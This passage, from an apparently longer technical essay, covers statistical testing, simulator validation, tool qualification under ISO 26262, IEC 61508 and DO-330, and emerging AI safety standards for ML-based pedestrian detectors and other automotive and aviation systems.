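| Dusk, child behind a van | 0.01% | 20% | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The tests produce about 201 failures in 3,000 runs, or 6.7%, while the true rate is about 0.005%. The count is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. The third scenario causes 200 times as many test failures as the second, but both contribute equally to the risk.

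Fixing many failures may therefore improve safety very little. A study of large IBM systems found many faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put their share at about a third of all faults, while Zhao and colleagues put it at over 60%. A clever search might find mostly faults like these, which ordinary driving would hardly ever reveal.

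### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. The program draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic and gives each run a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in traffic / probability of drawing it in the simulator

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the number of all runs.

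Suppose the car hits a pedestrian in one encounter in a million. With plain simulation, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(number of failures), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which take about 10⁸ runs to produce. If each run takes 1.2 minutes, as in one of the braking-system searches, the runs would take 228 years on one computer.

Now suppose that all the collisions happen when a pedestrian steps out late from behind a van at dusk, which is the case in one encounter in 10,000. The program draws only such scenarios, and the car fails in one run in 100. Every run has a weight of 1/10,000. After 10,000 runs and about 100 failures, the estimate is

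100 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

The relative error is again about 10%, but the runs take just over eight days. The saving depends on the failing runs having nearly equal weights. If the standard deviation of their weights is three times the mean, the same precision takes about 100,000 runs, because a few runs with large weights make up most of the sum.

Importance sampling can also give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the car also hits cyclists in low sun, in four encounters in a million. The true failure probability is then five in a million, but the program never samples a cyclist. It still reports one in a million with an error of 10%, and nothing in its output reveals the problem. More runs would reduce the reported error without correcting the estimate.

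Engineers can reserve some runs for ordinary traffic, so that every kind of scenario has a chance of appearing. If the car passes 1,000 of these runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of failures that the dangerous scenarios leave out. That bound is 3,000 times the reported estimate, so the extra runs provide very little reassurance about rare failures. Engineers have to base their choice of dangerous scenarios on other evidence, such as accident records and earlier searches.

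Calculating the weights also requires both probabilities. Engineers can estimate the first from traffic data. They know the second if they chose the sampling distribution themselves, but an evolutionary search has no simple formula for how likely it was to try a given scenario, so they cannot easily convert the failures it finds into a failure rate.

### Whether the simulator matches the road

A simulated result estimates how often the car fails in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues (2025) divide the difference between a simulated and a real-world estimate into three parts: chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce the first part and more real driving reduces the second, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

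Zhao and colleagues use invented numbers to illustrate how to check a simulator for bias. In 500 road tests, a car has 17 near misses, or 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulations, it has 45, or 2.25%. The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but they get only 83%, so they improve the simulator. The new version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, which meets the 95% requirement.

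The engineers then run 50,000 simulations and get a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the failure rate. But they have checked the simulator only to within two percentage points, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

The check hardly works for rare failures. If the true failure rate is one in a million, 500 road tests will almost certainly have no failures, and a simulator that cannot produce the failure will match their results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that engineers also need evidence about the physical models inside the simulator and how carefully its developers built it.

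In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and accept that simulation on faster computers has made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are now whether the test equipment works as intended and whether the oracle recognises every failure. Littlewood and Strigini also explain that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available for it, rejecting the common reading that they had set a fixed limit.

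### Combining evidence about the parts

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Proving safety by road tests alone would take a large fleet many years, a problem the paper calls the "approval trap". BMW instead measured the parts of the system and calculated the overall risk from those measurements.

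The calculation starts with a hazard. In one of their simplified examples, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and hitting it would kill someone in one case out of ten. If this hazard may cause at most one fatal accident in a billion hours, the system may fail to react with probability p, where

0.02 × p × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹, so p = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), so the complete system would need about two million trials without a failure. The rule of three, which gives a 95% bound instead of an average, requires six million. Both are too many times to stage the scene on a test track.

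Redundancy reduces the number of tests needed. In another example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively, which gives estimated miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters.

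Most of the saving in testing comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, heavy spray hides the pedestrian from all three sensors. The system's failure probability is then about ten times the calculated value, and 1,000 test encounters have only a 10% chance of including such a case. Butler and Finelli had already objected that no feasible experiment can establish independence at very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini added that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

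Werling and colleagues use sensors based on different physical principles and train their networks on separate data. They also model shared causes explicitly. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so treating the two as unrelated would understate the risk. A simulation then draws traffic situations and sensor errors from fitted distributions and estimates how often people would get hurt. This is much more practical than driving billions of miles, but it can include only dependencies that someone has identified.

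The calculation also leaves out software bugs. No widely accepted method can quantify them, so the framework relies on the development methods that the car industry's safety standard prescribes for each integrity level.

### When the traffic or the network changes

A failure rate applies to one system in one mix of conditions. Suppose a detector fails in one encounter in a million by day and one in 100,000 at night. If 10% of encounters happen at night, the overall rate is 1.9 in a million. If the manufacturer then sells the car to delivery companies and the share of encounters at night rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 4.6 in a million, although the car has not changed. BMW's framework therefore includes monitoring on the road, and the company can switch the system off on particular stretches if conditions no longer match the model.

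Retraining changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair to conventional software can make it worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that a repair has not done so. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a detector that learns to recognise cyclists in low sun may become worse at detecting children at dusk.

Test results from the old version still provide some evidence about the new one if engineers have reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider a case in which a manufacturer updates a car after it has completed the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed.

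| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old version, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch. This is because the old version started with a stronger claim, 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal. A manufacturer that can directly justify 90% confidence in that goal for the new version would do better to start from scratch.

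Even 99% is demanding for a retrained network, because copies trained with different random seeds can score the same on a test set and behave differently elsewhere. A manufacturer that retrains every month would have to drive the 19 million miles every month. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal to release new versions in stages, starting with a few cars and adding more as failure-free driving accumulates. This limits the harm from a bad version while there is still little evidence, but the first cars still carry passengers before anyone has shown that the new version is safe enough.

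## Whether the tools themselves must be trusted

Before a pedestrian detector reaches a car, one program has selected it, others have generated its tests, and a classifier may have selected which results an engineer looked at. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out that common training software, such as TensorFlow, was not designed to meet the requirements that safety standards set for development tools. One response is that this doesn't matter if someone checks the tools' output.

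### The argument from independent checking

The argument has three premises:

1. Safety is a property of the product. A car does not become more dangerous because an unreliable program helped to design it.
2. An independent check would catch any dangerous defect in the tool's output.
3. Engineers can trust the check itself.

If all three hold, an unreliable tool only wastes time, because its bad designs fail the check and never reach the road.

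Two detectors with identical weights are equally safe, even if an engineer designed one and a search found the other among 10,000 candidates. However, nobody can measure safety directly when the target is one failure in a billion hours, so standards also rely on evidence about how engineers built the product. Regulators disagree about how much this evidence should count. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the FAA is concerned that a draft aviation standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model.

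Whether the second premise holds depends on how independent the check is. Suppose a search returns a dangerously defective detector one time in ten, and the check misses 5% of the defective ones. If the misses are unrelated to how the defects arose, a defective detector gets through in 0.5% of searches. But if half the defects come from a flaw in the simulator, and the check uses the same simulator and misses all of those and 5% of the rest, the figure rises to 5.25%.

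Under the third premise, the check must be trusted instead of the tool. This helps only if the check is simpler than the tool or easier to verify.

### Where the check is strong

The argument works well for automatically generated tests of conventional code. Safety standards measure such tests by their coverage. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program brakes only if the time to collision is under four seconds, the detector reports a pedestrian, and the anomaly detector accepts the image. Four tests are enough: one in which all three conditions hold, and three in which only one fails, a different one each time.

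Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe neural networks and evolutionary programs that generate tests of this kind. A qualified commercial tool can then measure the tests' coverage, so a poor generator would produce low coverage. But coverage measures only how much of the code the tests ran. If the generator copies its expected results from what the program currently does, a program with the wrong time limit will pass every test, so the expected results need a separate check.

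Code coverage also reveals very little about a neural network. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a finding that a single random input covered 100% of a network's code.

Formal verification is a stronger check. An optimisation program can propose a design for a safety function, and a verification tool can then prove that the design obeys every safety rule. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues conclude that engineers can use unqualified AI software to propose the design. The remaining risk is that the engineers left out a rule or wrote one incorrectly.

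The same applies to proofs written by AI. If a language model writes a machine-checkable proof, a proof checker can examine every step, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof. People still have to read the statement it proves. For example, an emergency braking program could have a proof that memory errors will never crash it and still brake too late.

A check can also run while the product is in use. In the 1980s, engineers built a railway signalling system at SIL 4 in which an optimisation program proposed settings and a separately certified program, called a safety bag, checked them. This works because checking a route is far easier than finding a good one. A program can quickly check whether two trains have permission to use the same stretch of track. But to confirm that a camera image contains no pedestrian, a program would have to solve the original problem of detecting pedestrians.

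### Where the check is only a sample

An AutoML search has no equivalent of a proof checker. The usual check is a locked test set, which removes selection bias but contains only a sample of what the car will encounter. Suppose the chosen detector misses all wheelchair users, who make up one in 10,000 pedestrians. A test set with 2,000 independently chosen pedestrians has only an 18% chance of including one. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 pedestrians, and engineers might still overlook a single missed wheelchair user among the detector's ordinary misses.

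The argument therefore partly holds for AutoML. A locked test reliably catches a detector that misses 10% of all pedestrians, but to catch rare defects the engineers also need stress tests, a search for failures, and some confidence in the data and the search itself.

The argument fails if data from the same source is used both to select the detector and to verify it. For example, a simulator might draw a thin dark outline around every pedestrian. The search will favour detectors that rely on the outline, and these will do well in every later test in that simulator. Running more tests or dividing the simulated images into separate sets does not help, because all the images have the outline.

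Engineers at another company verified SMIRK, but their verification was only partly independent. It protects against overfitting and wishful thinking, not against a flaw in the simulator that produced all the images.

### Tool classes in the safety standards

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, includes the argument from independent checking in its rules. Engineers rate each tool on two scales, tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD). Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction cannot introduce an error into the product or hide one, and TI2 if it can. Tool error detection ranges from TD1, for high confidence that the project would prevent or detect the tool's errors, to TD3, for low confidence. Together the ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL).

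| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, so engineers can use any tool if they have a good enough check for its errors. They have to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 by showing that they can trust it for their purpose. They can cite successful past use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, test the tool itself, or use one developed to a safety standard. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 favours the last two.

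IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, sorts tools by how they could affect the product. A T1 tool, such as a text editor for requirements, contributes nothing to the running software. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a defect but cannot create one. The output of a T3 tool, such as a compiler, contributes to the running software or its data. For T2 and T3, engineers must assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it meets its specification, or other effective measures to control its errors.

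In aviation, a tool needs qualification if engineers use it to skip, reduce or automate a required activity without verifying its output. The standard DO-330 explains how to qualify it at one of five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software. Criterion 3 covers tools that could fail to detect an error. Criterion 2 covers verification tools whose results engineers also use to justify doing less of some other work. For the most critical software (DAL A), Criterion 1 leads to TQL-1, Criterion 2 to TQL-4 and Criterion 3 to TQL-5.

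The table classifies four tools for the pedestrian detector. All of them have impact TI2, and without a check they would be at TCL3.

| Tool | What an undetected error could do | Check that could lower the TCL | IEC 61508 | DO-330 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML search | Select a detector that misses children | Locked test on data from another source | T3 | 1 |
| Fault injector | Report protection against faults it never injected | Reading back the altered bits | T2 | 3 |
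| Test generator | Leave out dangerous scenarios | Coverage measured by a qualified tool | T2 | 3 |
| Test classifier | Hide failures or overstate coverage | Audits of random samples | T2 | 3, or 2 if its results justify skipping other tests |

A tool's class depends on how engineers use it. A fault injector is T2 if they use it to test a finished detector. In fault-aware training, the same injector helps to determine the weights, which makes it T3. A test generator also becomes T3 if engineers add the failures it finds to the training data.

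Engineers can test some of these tools fairly easily. They can check a fault injector by reading the memory after each injection to confirm that only the intended bit changed. They can check a test generator by planting weaknesses and seeing whether its tests find them, as in mutation testing. An AutoML search is harder to test because nobody knows the best detector in advance. Engineers can check that it trains each candidate with the settings it records, and that it finds the best setting in a small search space where they have already tried every option. These checks rule out some programming errors but do not show that the search will choose a safe detector.

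*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) argues that engineers who use machine-learning outputs in certification must validate them to a level of confidence that matches the target ASIL. It recommends language models for drafting hardware failure analyses, but calls for expert review and formal validation of everything the models produce, because they can generate plausible but false entries. At ASIL D, this checking could take almost as long as writing the analysis by hand.

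### Classes of AI use

Another classification applies specifically to AI. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues took it from a draft of what became ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It has four usage levels:

- **Level A:** AI is part of a safety-related system. A1 means that it can make automated decisions, and A2 that it cannot, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
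- **Level B:** engineers use AI only during development. B1 and B2 again depend on whether automated decision-making is possible, this time in the function under development.
- **Level C:** AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **Level D:** AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it.

A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes is at level A1. An AutoML search that produces it would be at B1.

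Each technology also belongs to one of three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. They cannot do so for Class II, but extra measures can compensate. For Class III, the available measures are not enough. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues put generated MC/DC tests and formally verified designs in Class I. A language tool that suggests hazards from written requirements qualifies for Class II if a safety expert checks its suggestions. General AI tools for software developers are in Class III, so engineers can use them alongside the required methods but not in place of them.

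The survey lists AutoML among the Class I and II methods without naming a measure that would justify this. It reports that in 2023 no safety standard had requirements for reducing systematic errors in AutoML.

As of December 2026, published guidance only partly settles whether AutoML tools must be trusted. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, has a clause on confidence in the frameworks and tools used to develop AI models. TR 5469 has a section on analysing how the training process can fail. Europe's aviation regulator expects applicants to qualify their training environment if they rely on it as evidence. All three apply to an AutoML search because it is part of training. But TR 5469 has no section on AutoML, and the engineers' accounts of ISO/PAS 8800 and the aviation scheme don't mention it. A project team still has to decide how many trials to allow, which records to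 keep and how to prevent a search from exploiting flaws in its validation data.

### AI standards in December 2026

| Document | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in general | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same field, with requirements | Draft |
| AMLAS | Machine learning in autonomous systems | Published guidance (2021), not a standard |
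| EASA NPA 2025-07 | AI in European aviation | Proposal |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control | Draft |

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by inadequate performance when nothing has broken. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains the main requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. For training, engineers must link each safety requirement to requirements on the data, in both directions. For testing, they verify the AI system by itself and then validate it as part of the car. After release, they monitor it, and any modified version needs approval again.

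Abbaspour and colleagues also derive requirements for a network that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. One requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The network produces at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so the first limit would allow 1,800 errors and the second only one. A detector could easily pass a test of the first limit and fail a test of the second, and linking requirements to tests does not reveal whether the requirements agree with each other.

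TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers without setting requirements. It covers simulated and physical testing, the limits of test coverage, fault models, and how to evaluate a system's vulnerability to random hardware failures. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. Voting on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. TR 5469 covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions, and the scope of TS 22440 Part 1, as given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, adds the use of AI to verify them. That would include test generators and classifiers.

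SMIRK's team followed AMLAS, guidance by Hawkins and colleagues. It sets out the evidence and argument engineers need at each stage of the machine-learning lifecycle, including a log of development decisions and tests on data the developers have not seen. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, notes that under AMLAS a safety argument has meaning only in the context of the whole system. A project that follows AMLAS still needs a standard such as ISO 26262 for hardware faults.

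### Aviation's two approaches

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, began its work on machine learning with general objectives, while the FAA, its American counterpart, began with individual projects.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under the objectives in EASA's earlier guidance, applicants must test the model on independent data, estimate limits on how much worse it could perform on new inputs, and show that converting it for the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour. If applicants claim that the training process reliably produces a safe model, they should qualify the training environment. EASA prefers them to rely on the finished model instead, which is close to the argument from independent checking. Even so, EASA will at first accept only systems in which the machine-learned part is below the two highest assurance levels.

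EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn this kind of guidance into detailed specifications that also meet requirements of the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

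The FAA instead agrees with each applicant on what evidence is needed. Its first example was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot makes the decision, so the network needed only DAL D, the lowest level with any safety requirements. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training tools and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing that this evidence meets its rules.

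Dmitriev and colleagues explain why DAL D is much easier to meet. The aviation software standard DO-178C normally requires engineers to trace each part of the software to a requirement, which is practically impossible for a network's weights. But engineers can treat the trained network as a set of "low-level requirements", and the rules for those do not apply at DAL D. The network can therefore comply even though nobody can explain its weights. This is reasonable for advice that a pilot can ignore, but it does not solve the problem for an emergency brake.

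The joint standard ED-324 / ARP6983 is meant to bring the two approaches together. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, says that the first edition will cover only supervised learning and will exclude learning in operation and anything above DAL C. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The two organisations missed their target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives 31 December 2026 as the target for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information and use cases.

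### A case study with a battery

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a neural network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then release gas into the passenger compartment or overheat uncontrollably.

Skoglund and colleagues paired the network with a simple monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. The monitor contains no AI, so engineers can develop it under ISO 26262, while the network comes under ISO/PAS 8800. The team then took the standard list of sensor faults, such as a stuck or drifting reading, and made the monitor or the network responsible for each.

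To test the network, they injected stuck-at-0 and stuck-at-1 faults into 62 bit positions of each input. The inputs were voltage, current and temperature, given as 64-bit values scaled to between 0 and 1. Stuck-at-0 faults changed the temperature data the most, yet temperature faults caused the smallest errors in the estimate and voltage faults the largest, so the size of an input error is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

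The effect also depended on the battery's charge. At a scaled voltage of 0.4, one exponent bit is 0, and if that bit is stuck at 1, the network receives 1.6. At scaled voltages of 0.5 or more, the bit is already 1, so the fault has no effect. The fault therefore did harm only below about 44% charge, and a short test on a full battery would have missed it.

A range check would catch the 1.6, because the input should never exceed 1. But if a high exponent bit sticks at 0, the 0.4 becomes almost zero, which is within the range. The monitor would need another way to recognise that fault, such as comparing the input with a second sensor.

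The experiments show that the network needs protection, but Skoglund and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the monitor provides it. They also measured the size of each error without separating underestimates from overestimates, although only underestimates can cause overcharging. The network's training data came from six discharge cycles and no charging. The study usefully shows how to divide work between two standards, but it leaves the third premise, that engineers can trust the check, untested.

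### Records and repeatability

Engineers can check a tool's work only if they know what it did. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants the whole process documented, so that an auditor can trace each version of a model back through its training runs to the raw data. For an AutoML search, the records should include:

- the versions of the data, the labels and the division into training, validation and test sets
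- the versions of the search program, training software, drivers and hardware
- the search space, the scoring formula and the random seeds
- the settings and score of every trial, including failed and abandoned ones
- each use of the test set, with the reason for it
- a digital fingerprint of the chosen model's weights, so that anyone can confirm that the model in the car is the one that passed the tests.

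Training twice with the same random seed can produce different models. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics chips often add numbers in whatever order they become available, and over millions of training steps the small differences can lead to different weights. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. If they can't, they need to archive the trained model because they may not be able to reproduce it.

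Repeatable training makes errors easier to investigate but no less likely. For example, a search with a faulty scoring formula will select the same bad detector every time.

If engineers use a language model over the internet, the supplier may change or withdraw it, so a test generator that relies on it may behave differently after passing qualification. Engineers can save and rerun the tests already generated, but they need a fixed version of the model to generate comparable new ones.

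### Re-verification after a change

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that fine-tuning a network changes its weights and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. If a supplier validates a general vision model and several car makers adapt it, each car maker therefore has to verify its own adapted model.

EASA expects an analysis of which objectives a change affects. The table shows a possible result of such an analysis for the pedestrian detector.

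| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, even with the same data and settings | All tests of the detector and of the braking system, including fault injection |
| Conversion of the weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers | Accuracy, timing and fault injection, plus a comparison with the original outputs |
| A new chip with the same weights | Timing, hardware fault injection and a comparison of outputs |
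| A new confidence threshold | Miss and false-alarm rates, and braking tests |
| A new version of the test classifier | Its audit, and the sorting of old recordings |

Engineers need to repeat fault injection after retraining because flipped bits may affect the new weights differently, and a range limit that worked for the old weights may be too tight or too loose for the new ones.

The records are also needed when someone finds an error in a tool after release. Suppose engineers discover that one version of their fault injector never changed the top exponent bit, where flips do the most harm. Complete records would let them list every detector whose safety case used results from that version and repeat those campaigns, rather than having to treat all their fault-injection results as doubtful.
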